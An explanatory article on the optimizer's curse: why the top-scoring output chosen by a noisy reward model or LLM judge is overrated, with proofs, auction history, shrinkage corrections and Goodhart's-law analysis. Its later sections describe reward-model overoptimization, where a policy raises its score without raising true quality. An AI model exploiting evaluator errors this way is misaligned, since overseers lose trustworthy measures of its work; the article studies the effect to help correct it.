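# The optimizer's curse when a noisy learned evaluator selects AI outputs

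## Why the best-scoring output tends to be overrated

When someone chooses the option with the highest estimated value and the estimates are uncertain, the chosen option's estimate exceeds its real value on average. This effect, called the optimizer's curse, occurs even if each estimate, taken alone, is right on average. The name comes from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), which studied the effect in decision analysis, the discipline that helps organizations choose among projects and investments. The effect also occurs in AI. Developers often have a language model write many answers to one question, score them automatically and keep the one with the best score. They also train models to produce answers that score well. Because the scores contain errors, selection favors answers that were scored too high.

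### Policies, evaluators and selection

A language model samples its words partly at random, so it can produce many different responses to the same prompt. The model that produces the responses is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The evaluator is the machine or person that scores them.

One common evaluator is the reward model, a neural network that maps a prompt and a response to a single number. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses that people have compared, so that the preferred response gets the higher number. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade outputs. Verifiers check an output against a more reliable standard, such as a known answer. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) used several kinds of evaluator: an exact match with the reference answer, a program that tests whether two mathematical expressions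 are equivalent, test cases for generated code, and a small LLM judge that replied yes or no. Human raters are also evaluators, but they are slow and expensive.

All of these evaluators make mistakes. A faulty program can pass every test if no test covers the fault. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) measured how well frontier models used as judges check detailed grading criteria for research reports and coding work, and found substantial noise even in the advanced ones. An output's score is the value the evaluator gives it, its true quality is the value it really has, and the evaluator's error is the score minus the true quality. This subtraction requires a common scale, which is easy when both numbers are pass rates and harder with reward models. As Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) explain in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, training on comparisons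 captures only relative preferences within a prompt, so a raw score of 3 on one prompt need not mean the same as a 3 on another.

Best-of-n sampling, the simplest way to use an evaluator, draws n responses to one prompt, scores each, and returns the one with the highest score. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe it as widely used in practice. It does not change the policy. Every response it returns is one the policy produced unaided, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, and a rare kind of response can be selected only if it appears among the n draws.

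In reinforcement learning, the policy produces responses, the evaluator scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. This cycle repeats many times. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, includes both reinforcement learning and best-of-n in the standard recipe, in which developers train a reward model and then optimize against it. Best-of-n is easier to analyze because selection happens only once, as an explicit step.

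### The curse and its proof

Smith and Winkler's result concerns a decision maker who has an estimate of the value of each of n options and chooses the option with the highest estimate. If she takes the estimates at face value, she should expect the chosen option to be worth less than its estimate, even when the estimates are unbiased. Unbiased here means that for any given set of true values, each estimate equals its option's true value on average.

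The proof takes three lines, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives it in compact form. Call the option with the highest score w, for winner, and the option with the highest true quality b, for best. They may or may not be the same option. Then

score(w) − quality(w) ≥ score(b) − quality(w) ≥ score(b) − quality(b)

The first inequality holds because no option scores higher than w, and the second because no option is truly better than b. Averaged over the errors, the last term is zero because b's score, like every other option's, is unbiased. The first term must therefore average zero or more. This term is the winner's overstatement, the amount by which its score exceeds its true quality.

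The argument does not require errors to follow a bell curve, to be independent or to be equally large for every option. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds that the average overstatement is zero if the truly best option is certain to be chosen and positive otherwise.

The assumption of unbiased scores needs care with a machine evaluator, because many reward models and judges always give the same output the same score. Their error on a given answer is therefore fixed, and rescoring the answer will not average it away. The randomness comes from which answers the policy happens to produce. Such an evaluator counts as unbiased if its overestimates and underestimates cancel among answers of the same true quality. Real evaluators often fail even this looser test. If a judge overrates long answers, for example, the winner will tend to be long as well as to have a lucky error.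 *Decision System Engineering* (2026) notes more generally that when biases differ between options, selection picks up the bias too. The optimizer's curse is the overestimation that would remain if every such bias were removed.

In Smith and Winkler's first example, three options all have a true value of exactly 0. Each estimate is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so no estimate is biased. The highest of the three estimates averages 3/(2√π), or about 0.85. Since the selected option's true value is 0, its estimate is too high by about 0.85 on average. For any three equally good options with estimates like these, the average overstatement is about 85% of the estimates' standard deviation.

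The overestimate grows with the number of options, but at a diminishing rate. It is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. Muehlhauser, in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, quotes a figure of around 2 for thirty options from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook. The AI version of this example is a prompt to which the policy always gives equally good answers. Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, note that when a judge's scores vary at random, the top score can climb as n grows even though all candidates have the same mean score. Someone who watched only the top score would wrongly conclude that the answers were steadily improving.

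Errors that all candidates share do not contribute to the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by a fixed amount, with equal chances. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case an overrated option wins, and the average overstatement is half the fixed amount. If the errors always move together, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average overstatement is zero. Similarly, if a judge overrates every answer to a prompt by the same amount, the same answer still wins. Errors affect selection only to the extent that they differ between candidates for the same prompt.

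### Bidders and choosers

Oil engineers encountered a version of the problem decades before Smith and Winkler. In the early 1960s the Atlantic Refining Company bought almost everything it had bid on at a sale of drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico, which strained its budget for a couple of years, according to AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists. Its researchers traced the trouble to selection. Some companies overestimate the value of a tract and others underestimate it, and the winning bidder is usually one that overestimated. Three of the researchers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, published the analysis in 1971 and called the effect the winner's curse. They advised companies to bid about 30% of their own estimate, depending on the competition and the uncertainty.

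*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) brought the idea to a wider audience of economists and collected the evidence. In one experiment, business students bid for jars of coins worth $8.00. Their estimates averaged $5.13, well below the true value, but the average winning bid was $10.01. Field evidence is mixed. One study of 1,223 Gulf leases from 1954 to 1969 found an average loss of $192,128 per lease, while a later study, using different assumptions about interest rates and oil prices, found that firms made money. Even in the later study, 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more by bidding less.

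Thaler also separates two meanings of the curse. In the harsher one, the winner pays more than the prize is worth and loses money. In the milder one, the prize is worth less than the winner estimated, so the winner is disappointed but may still profit. The milder meaning carries over to a single decision maker. Harrison and March extended it this way in a 1984 paper on what they called postdecision surprise, the gap between what a choice turns out to be worth and the chooser's estimate. Smith and Winkler took the term from them.

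The selection effect is the same for bidders and choosers, but their situations differ in ways that affect the remedy. A bidder has one estimate of one object, cannot see her rivals' estimates, and pays what she bids if she wins. More rivals give her a reason to bid higher, because she must outbid them, and a reason to bid lower, because winning against many rivals is stronger evidence that she has overestimated. She can protect herself by estimating the object's value on the assumption that she has won, and bidding below that. Thaler notes that the winner's curse could not occur if every bidder reasoned this way. How far bidders do so is a question of strategy, which *Decision System Engineering* distinguishes from the selection effect.

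Unlike a bidder in an auction, a program that runs best-of-n has no rivals, pays no price, and can see all n scores. Lowering every score by the same amount, as a cautious bidder lowers a bid, would make expectations more realistic but wouldn't change which output wins. Only an adjustment that treats some scores more skeptically than others can do that. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate toward a prior expectation, is such an adjustment when some estimates are noisier than others.

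All the bidders in an oil auction want the same tract, which has one true value, much like the three options worth 0, but candidate answers usually differ in quality. A chooser can therefore be wrong about which answer is best as well as about how good it is.

Researchers often overlook this effect, even though it is easy to prove. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) sampled 55 papers on data-driven decisions from *Management Science*, which published Smith and Winkler's article, and found that all but two evaluated their decision rules with a method vulnerable to the winner's curse.

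### An inflated score and a worse choice

In Smith and Winkler's second example, the three options have different true values, −Δ, 0 and +Δ, and the estimates are again unbiased with a standard deviation of 1. As the separation Δ grows, noise is less likely to push a worse option to the top, so the overstatement shrinks. The 2006 paper greatly exaggerated how fast it shrinks. After a reader alerted them, Smith and Winkler attributed the mistake to an error in their simulation and published new figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). At a separation of 1.0, the average overstatement is 0.54, not 0.22, and the best option is selected 73% of the time.

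The correction does not describe the error, but the old numbers match the winner's estimate minus the true value of the *best* option, rather than the winner's own true value. At a separation of 1.0, the highest estimate averages about 1.22, which is 0.22 above the best option's value of 1. Subtracting the old column from the new one therefore gives the true value that the chooser loses, on average, by sometimes picking the wrong option.

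| Separation Δ | Overstatement (corrected) | Figure published in 2006 | True value lost | Right choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 66% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 73% |
| 1.6 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 87% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

Overstatement is largest when the options are equally good, and then it doesn't matter which one is chosen. The loss from wrong choices peaks at a separation of around 0.8 to 1.0, where the options differ enough for a mistake to matter and the estimates are still noisy enough to cause one.

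*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a study of business experiments, splits the winner's overestimate, which is its estimate minus its true value, into two parts. The first is the winner's estimate minus the best option's true value. The second is the best option's true value minus the winner's true value. This second part is the regret, the value lost by deploying the wrong option. At a separation of 1.0, the overestimate is 0.54, of which the first part is 0.22 and regret is 0.32. Regret depends only on which option wins, not on its estimate, so a method that corrects the estimate may not improve the choice. In the paper's simulations, methods that did well on one target could do badly on another.

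An inflated score causes harm when someone relies on the number itself, for instance to decide whether an answer is good enough to release or to report how much a system has improved. The person who receives the answer may never see the score, but is harmed because the evaluator failed to select a better answer from the n candidates.

Neither harm implies that selection was a mistake. Gelman (2026), in a blog post titled *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse lies in the optimistic estimate and that the optimizer's decisions need not be bad. The numbers above support this. At a separation of 1.0, an option picked at random is worth 0 on average and the top-scoring option about 0.68, though its estimate is 1.22. Extra candidates make the chosen output worse only under further conditions on the evaluator's errors.

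In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) found that using more test questions to select instructions removed most of the overstatement in their scores but did not reliably produce better instructions. They had Qwen language models repeatedly rewrite their own task instructions, and kept the best of four rewrites whenever it scored higher than the current version on a small set of test questions. They measured true quality on a separate set of 600 questions that played no part in the selection. In the first round, when each loop had selected only once, the measured gain of the rewrites it kept exceeded the real gain by an average of 9.1 percentage points with 16 test questions, 3.2 points with 64 and 0.1 with 256. After many rounds on the same questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points above their real accuracy with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points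 above it with 256. Real gains grew with the number of test questions on a task of classifying questions by type, but not on grade-school mathematics.

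## How much of a winning score is error

How much the winner's score overstates its true quality depends on how much the candidates vary in true quality and how much the evaluator's errors vary from one candidate to another. When Smith and Winkler gave three options the same true value, the winner's whole lead was error. Candidate answers usually differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. If quality and error both follow normal distributions, a short calculation shows how much of the lead is real and how much is error.

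### The normal model

Suppose a policy answers one prompt n times. Each answer has a true quality X, an independent draw from a normal distribution. The evaluator's error Z is also normal, averages zero and does not depend on the answer's quality, so the answer's score is S = X + Z. The variances of independent quantities add, which means that Var(S) = Var(X) + Var(Z). The reliability of the scores, r, is the share of their variance that comes from true quality:

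r = Var(X) / Var(S)

Reliability is 1 for a perfect evaluator. It is 0 when all the answers are equally good and only error separates their scores.

On average, the highest of n scores exceeds the mean score by sd(S) × mₙ, where sd(S) is the standard deviation of the scores and mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The values of m₂, m₃ and m₄ are 0.56, 0.85 and 1.03, which are the overestimates for two, three and four equally good options.

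An answer can score well because it is good or because its error happens to be positive. In the normal model, quality accounts on average for a fraction r of an answer's distance from the mean score, and error accounts for the rest. An answer that scores one point above the mean is therefore r points better than average, in expectation. The same holds for the winner, because best-of-n looks only at the scores, and winning reveals nothing about an answer's error that the scores did not already reveal. It follows that, on average,

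winner's score − mean = sd(S) × mₙ

winner's true quality − mean = r × sd(S) × mₙ

overstatement = (1 − r) × sd(S) × mₙ

A fraction 1 − r of the winner's lead is error, regardless of the number of candidates, n. The lead grows with n, and the overstatement grows in proportion to the lead. *Decision System Engineering* gives an equivalent formula for the overstatement, sd(Z) × √(1 − r) × mₙ.

The true gain also has a simple expression in terms of correlation. In this model the correlation between score and quality is sd(X)/sd(S), which is the square root of r. Substituting it into the second equation gives

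true gain = correlation × sd(X) × mₙ

A perfect evaluator would gain sd(X) × mₙ, so the correlation is the fraction of that gain that the actual evaluator achieves. This fraction is larger than the reliability. With a reliability of 0.25, three quarters of the winner's lead is error, but the correlation is 0.5, so selection still achieves half of the possible gain.

The table covers two evaluators, with true quality having a standard deviation of 1. The first evaluator's errors also have a standard deviation of 1, and the second's have a standard deviation of 3. Gains are relative to the average answer.

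| Candidates | True gain, perfect evaluator | Score gain, sd(Z) = 1 | True gain, sd(Z) = 1 | Score gain, sd(Z) = 3 | True gain, sd(Z) = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 3.26 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 5.58 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 7.93 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 10.25 | 1.03 |

When quality and error are equally spread, reliability is 0.5 and, on average, half of the winner's lead is error. With 16 candidates, the winner scores 2.50 above average but is only 1.25 better. Tripling the spread of the errors lowers reliability to 0.1. The winner's lead in score more than doubles, to 5.58, while its true lead falls to 0.56. Someone who compared the two evaluators by their winners' scores would prefer the worse one.

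True quality rises with n in every column, but the returns diminish quickly because mₙ grows roughly as √(2 ln n) for large n. Going from 16 candidates to 1,000 takes about 60 times as much sampling and does not quite double the true gain. The gain never turns into a loss, but this depends on the errors being normally distributed and can fail when extreme errors are more common than a normal distribution allows.

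Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove the correlation form of the result and check it by simulation. They drew pairs of scores and qualities from a joint normal distribution, kept the pair with the highest score, and repeated this 20,000 times for each setting. The average quality of the winners stayed within 0.011 standard deviations of the formula. At a correlation of 0.5, with 4,096 candidates, selection achieved 50.2% of a perfect evaluator's gain. In a run with 100,000 trials per setting and up to 16,384 candidates, the largest discrepancy was 0.007. Both simulations used the distributions that the proof assumes, so they confirm the algebra but are not evidence that real evaluators behave this way.

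The paper also gives the number of candidates needed to make up for a noisy evaluator. In the table, an evaluator with sd(Z) = 3 needs about 1,000 candidates to match a perfect evaluator with four. When the perfect evaluator has n candidates and n is very large, the number needed approaches n raised to the power 1/correlation². Reddy M and Karmakar warn that this approximation greatly exaggerates the number at practical sizes. In this example, it would give about a million candidates instead of a thousand.

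The formula was less accurate for evaluators that were not simulated from it. In one of the paper's experiments, the candidates were short computer programs, and running a program revealed its true quality. A simple learned evaluator had a correlation of about 0.50 with quality, but with 4,096 candidates its selections reached only 0.32 of the quality that a perfect check achieved. LLM judges of Python code did better than the formula predicted. Their correlation was about 0.12, yet with 32 candidates they reached 0.74 of the perfect check's result. Part of this gap comes from the measure, which divides the quality of the judge's selection by that of the perfect check's selection without first subtracting the quality of an average output, so a judge with no skill would do well if most of the code already worked. The judges' scores were also coarse and bunched near the top, which lowers an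 ordinary correlation more than it harms the ranking. When Reddy M and Karmakar used the rank order of the scores and the actual distribution of quality, their predictions for 21 coding problems had a median error of about 4 percentage points.

### Reliability within a prompt

A real difference in average answer quality between prompts has no effect on which answer wins, just like an error that all the candidates share. A judge can correctly score every answer to an easy question higher than the answers to a hard one, but this does not help it choose among answers to the same question. The reliability and correlation in the formulas must therefore be calculated from answers to the same prompt.

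Pooling answers from many prompts can make an evaluator look much better at selection than it is. The noisier evaluator in the table has a within-prompt correlation with quality of 0.32. If the average quality of answers also varies between prompts, with a standard deviation of 2, and the evaluator tracks this variation perfectly, its correlation with quality over all answers is 0.60, even though it selects no better.

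Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this difference on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Each prompt had four responses from Llama models: two from a 70-billion-parameter model, one from the same model under different instructions, and one from a larger model. GPT-5, the judge, scored each response from 0 to 100, and a reference score from the dataset served as the measure of true quality. Landesberg then calculated recovery, which is the gain over random selection from using the judge, as a fraction of the gain from perfect selection. In the normal model, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation.

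The judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 over all responses but at 0.27 within prompts, and recovery was 21.0%. The judge picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, and the two sets of scores largely agreed on these differences. The judge also used only about 20 distinct values, so 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt received identical scores. When responses tie for the top score, the choice between them is random.

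Landesberg then ran five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Correlation, all responses | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

For all five judges, recovery is within six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation, which is close to what the normal model predicts. Landesberg treats the pattern as descriptive because five is a small sample, and his other tests fit it less closely. On 300 prompts from another benchmark, RewardBench 2, the within-prompt correlation was 0.63 but recovery was 87%. The test most like ordinary best-of-n, which drew all four candidates from a single policy, had a within-prompt correlation of 0.29 and a recovery of only 2.2%,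 but it covered just 24 prompts.

Reliability also depends on how much the candidates differ in quality. Because r equals Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)), a more varied pool of answers has a higher reliability even if the evaluator's errors stay the same. Landesberg's dataset included a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt. When he added these responses to the comparison, the judge's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although it was no better at telling the other four responses apart. A reliability measured on a mixture of good and terrible answers will therefore be too high for a policy whose answers are all similar.

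On a set of mathematics problems, by contrast, each answer was either right or wrong, and 70% of the variance in correctness lay within prompts. The overall correlation was 0.38 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, a smaller gap than in the main benchmark. Recovery was still only about 30%.

### Shrinking scores toward the mean

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat a score as evidence about quality and not as quality itself. The decision maker starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the options' true values before she sees any estimates. She then uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior with each estimate, and chooses the option with the highest posterior mean, which is its expected true value given the evidence. In the normal model the posterior mean is a weighted average:

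corrected score = r × score + (1 − r) × prior mean

Shrinkage moves each score further toward the prior mean when reliability is lower. With 16 candidates, a reliability of 0.5 and a prior mean of 0, it reduces the winner's average score from 2.50 to 1.25, which is the winner's average true quality.

Replacing each score with its posterior mean removes the optimizer's curse for distributions of any shape, provided that the prior and the assumed distribution of errors are right. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* explains that once all the scores are known, so is the winner, and the winner's expected true quality is by definition its posterior mean. The winner's true quality therefore equals its posterior mean on average over many decisions. The same post shows that choosing the highest posterior mean gives, on average, a true quality at least as high as choosing the highest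 raw score.

The weight r does not depend on n, even though the overstatement grows with n. A larger pool produces a higher winning score, so taking the same fraction off its lead makes a larger correction. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) proves more generally that an option's posterior distribution is the same whether or not the calculation accounts for the option's selection on its estimate. The paper concludes that a well-calibrated prior is what matters.

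A wrong prior leaves part of the overstatement in place. Suppose that quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, but the developer believes that quality has a standard deviation of 2. She will use a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.5, and will expect the best of 16 answers to be 2.00 better than average when it is really 1.25 better. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* suggests that people usually err in this direction, because those who know little about the options tend to choose a prior that is too wide. When the prior mean is uncertain, Smith and Winkler propose a hierarchical prior, which treats that mean as unknown. Each estimate then shrinks toward a mixture of the decision maker's initial guess and the average of the estimates. In best-of-n, the average score of the n candidates could serve as that average. It would not reveal an error common to all of them, because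 such an error shifts the average as well.

Finding the right weight is difficult because neither quality nor error is directly visible. Scoring the same answer several times reveals only one-off error, which changes each time. It misses persistent error, which recurs whenever the evaluator scores the same or a similar answer. A reward model that always gives an answer the same score would look perfectly reliable on a repeat test, even if most of the variation in its scores were error. This is why the formula in *Decision System Engineering* uses the variance of the whole error.

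A developer who has a trusted measure of quality for a sample of answers can estimate the weight by regressing quality on score among answers to the same prompt. The slope is the average increase in quality that goes with a one-point increase in score. It equals the reliability when S = X + Z, but real scores often use a different scale from quality. In Landesberg's main benchmark, an extra point of reference quality went with only 0.18 extra points of judge score. Given the within-prompt correlation of 0.27, this implies that a one-point lead in score corresponded to about 0.4 points of quality. Using the squared correlation, 0.07, as the weight would have shrunk the lead far too much.

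### Why the same answer usually still wins

If every candidate has the same prior mean and error variance, the same increasing formula corrects every score, so the correction cannot change their order. For example, scores of 2.5 and 1.8 might become 1.25 and 0.90.

Landesberg found this in practice when he recalibrated all five judges with a method that adjusts scores to match the reference labels but never reverses their order. The overall correlation with the reference rose by about 23% on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points. Reddy M and Karmakar got a more troubling result when they applied the same kind of recalibration to a code judge. It cut the judge's average error by about 30% on problems that were not used to fit the recalibration. But the judge had scored most code too low, so the correction generally raised scores, even for programs the judge already overrated.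 For the most overrated programs in the sample, the average gap between score and quality widened from 0.52 to 0.76.

If errors are not normal, ranking answers by score can put them in the wrong order even when the error variances are equal. Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations*, prove that the highest score is always the best choice when errors are normal with equal variance, and give a counterexample for other errors. Suppose quality is either −1 or +1 and the error is either −10 or +10. A score of 9 can only be −1 + 10, and a score of −9 can only be +1 − 10, so the answer that scores −9 is better.

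### When some scores are noisier than others

Shrinkage can change the choice when the evaluator scores some candidates more accurately than others. An LLM judge might score a short calculation with little error but a long, unfamiliar argument with a lot of error. The long argument is then more likely to get an extreme score, high or low, and so more likely to get the highest score in the pool.

The blogger titotal simulated this with charities in *The best cause will disappoint you*. The true effects of 30 projects had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 for the 15 "grounded" projects and 200 for the 15 "speculative" ones. The best-looking project was speculative 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. This happens because, under the normal model, the best-looking speculative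 project has an average estimate of about 388 lives but an average true effect of about 78, while the best-looking grounded project averages about 194 and 155.

Smith and Winkler's formula gives the grounded estimates a weight of 0.8 and the speculative ones a weight of 0.2, so a speculative project needs an estimate four times as high to rank equally. The order within each type does not change. With these weights, a grounded project ranked first about 90% of the time in titotal's simulation. Choosing between the best-looking project of each type gave the right answer about 75% of the time, up from about 30% without the weights. The corrected ranking also saved more lives on average than always choosing the best-looking grounded project, because an exceptional speculative project could still win.

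Calculating these weights requires knowing the spread of true effects, which titotal knew because he had set it. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues study what a chooser can do without knowing it. In their problem, each of n boxes has a hidden reward drawn from the same unknown distribution. The chooser sees an unbiased estimate of each reward, with normal error, and knows how noisy each estimate is. If she knew the distribution of rewards, she should choose the box with the highest posterior mean, but she cannot calculate posterior means without it.

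Choosing the option with the highest estimate can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose each of 1,000 boxes has a one in 1,000 chance of holding a reward of 1,000 and otherwise holds nothing, so the average reward is 1. The reward estimates are extremely noisy for about 40 boxes and exact for the rest. One of the noisy boxes will almost certainly have the highest estimate, and Azizzadenesheli and colleagues prove that its expected reward is at most 4. Choosing the best of the boxes with exact estimates gives an expected reward of more than 300.

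Azizzadenesheli and colleagues prove that subtracting a penalty from each estimate in proportion to its noise, then choosing the highest result, can also be arbitrarily bad. A small penalty per unit of noise does not exclude the extremely noisy boxes, while a large one excludes good boxes with only moderate noise. Some pools contain enough boxes of both kinds that every choice of penalty fails. Bayesian shrinkage avoids this because the weight it gives an estimate depends on the ratio of the noise to the spread of true rewards, and falls toward zero when the noise is very large.

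Their own rule is to discard the noisiest boxes and take the highest estimate among the rest. Since the chooser does not know how much noise is too much, she picks the fraction to keep at random. If a fraction c of the boxes has sufficiently small noise, the rule's expected reward is at least c²/20 of what someone who could see every reward would get. This guarantee is weak, only one eightieth when half the boxes qualify, but it holds for any distribution of rewards and shows that the loss does not grow without limit as the number of boxes increases. When almost all the boxes are very noisy, no rule can do much better than choosing at random, even if the chooser knows the distribution.

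The rule requires only the order of the boxes from least to most noisy. That could suit LLM judges, whose stated uncertainty is inaccurate in size but carries some information. When Landesberg asked a judge for 95% confidence intervals, they contained the reference score only 74% of the time, but the judge's choice tended to lose more quality on prompts with wider intervals. However, he compared uncertainty between prompts, and for the rule to work, it would have to be informative among answers to the same prompt.

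## When drawing more candidates makes the chosen output worse

In the normal model, drawing more candidates always improves the chosen output on average, because answers with higher scores are better on average. This relationship depends on the model's assumptions and can fail. In the normal model, the curve of average true quality against score is a straight line with slope r. With another evaluator, extra candidates can make the chosen output worse on average only if this curve falls somewhere. At large n, the highest scores are the ones that matter. If the curve falls there, answers with exceptional scores are worse on average than answers with merely good ones.

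### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimize for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. Regressional and extremal Goodhart require only selection. Causal Goodhart involves someone intervening in the system, and adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals.

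In regressional Goodhart, the score is true quality plus independent noise, as in the normal model, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between score and quality holds for ordinary cases but breaks down at extreme scores. The evaluator may have learned a simplified relationship, such as a curve that omits terms that are tiny in ordinary data but large elsewhere. Selection then moves toward the cases where those terms are large. For example, a reward model trained on answers of ordinary length might learn that longer is better and give its highest score to a rambling answer longer than any in its training data. The relationship can also change outright, as when a wind gauge starts to read too low because the wind exceeds its design limits. *Embedded Agency*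 (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. It describes the regressional kind as easier to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects for it, and the extremal kind as harder to anticipate, because the change can be sharp.

Independent errors cannot make selection worse than picking an answer at random. If an answer's error is unrelated to its quality, improving the answer cannot lower its chance of being selected, so better answers are selected at least as often as worse ones. This holds for any distribution of errors, but with some distributions a large pool does no better than a small one.

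### Rare but enormous errors

Suppose an evaluator scores 99 answers in 100 exactly and gives the remaining one a huge bonus that has nothing to do with its quality. The bonuses vary so much that the answer with the largest one always wins. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of 16 candidates is on average 1.50 better than a random answer, because usually none of the 16 has a bonus. With 100 candidates, a bonus decides the winner 63% of the time and the average gain falls to 0.92. With 1,000 candidates, a bonus almost always decides the winner, which is then on average no better than a random answer.

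Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a level falls more slowly than any exponential as the level rises. Their theorem keeps only answers that score above a threshold, and then raises the threshold without limit, much as best-of-n does when n grows. It makes three assumptions:

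- Error is independent of quality.
- Error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. When the sum of two such errors is very large, one enormous error is usually responsible.
- Quality has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail than error.

Under these assumptions, the scores of the surviving answers rise without limit, but their expected quality eventually returns to the average for all answers.

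The proof depends on how much more likely a better answer is to pass the threshold. Suppose errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1. An answer of quality 1 is then 110 times as likely as an answer of quality 0 to score above 5, and about 15,000 times as likely to score above 10. This ratio grows with the threshold, so stricter selection favors quality more strongly. Now suppose errors are heavy-tailed, with a probability of 1/z³ of exceeding z. The better answer is only 1.95 times as likely to score above 5, 1.37 times as likely to score above 10, and 1.03 times as likely to score above 100. At very high thresholds, quality has almost no effect on which answers pass.

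Average quality can rise with score and then fall. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reports a negative correlation between score and true value among the top scores when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true value's. When errors are normally distributed, it finds only a very weak form of Goodhart's law.

A companion theorem shows that expected quality grows without limit as the threshold rises if errors are independent of quality, their tail is light (thinner than any exponential, as with normal errors), and quality has no upper limit.

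Kwa and colleagues mainly studied reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which discourages a policy from moving far from its original distribution of outputs, as measured by KL divergence. If scores under the original policy are heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence. They make answers scoring above a very high level t slightly more likely, raising their probability to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average score, however large t is, while the KL divergence shrinks toward zero as t grows. If true quality is light-tailed, such a small change in the policy cannot raise it much. The argument does not require error and quality to be independent.

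Reward models may not have heavy-tailed errors in practice. Kwa and colleagues used a reward model called Starling to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and the scores were approximately normally distributed. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also ran an automated search for high-scoring strings. They found that a policy producing the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats but raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings, and the distribution of scores is only indirect evidence about errors. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, true quality should keep rising with more optimization, but experiments such as those in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) find that it eventually falls. Kwa and colleagues think the most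 likely explanation is that errors depend on quality.

They give an example in which errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but the light-tail guarantee still fails. Quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of answers within one standard deviation of average quality, and scores all other answers exactly. Answers that score 2 have an average quality of about 0.9, while answers that score 4 average about 0.3, because a mediocre answer with a large positive error is much more common than an answer of quality 4. As the threshold rises further, expected quality approaches 1, the upper edge of the noisy range. The paper gives this limit as 0, but either way quality stays bounded. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) has since formalized Goodhart's law without assuming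 independence.

### The contest between right and wrong answers

The evaluator's errors can also depend on quality when answers are either right or wrong, as in mathematics. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) analyze this case in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. If a fraction p of the policy's answers to a problem are correct, n draws yield about np correct answers and n(1 − p) wrong ones. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer scores higher than every wrong answer.

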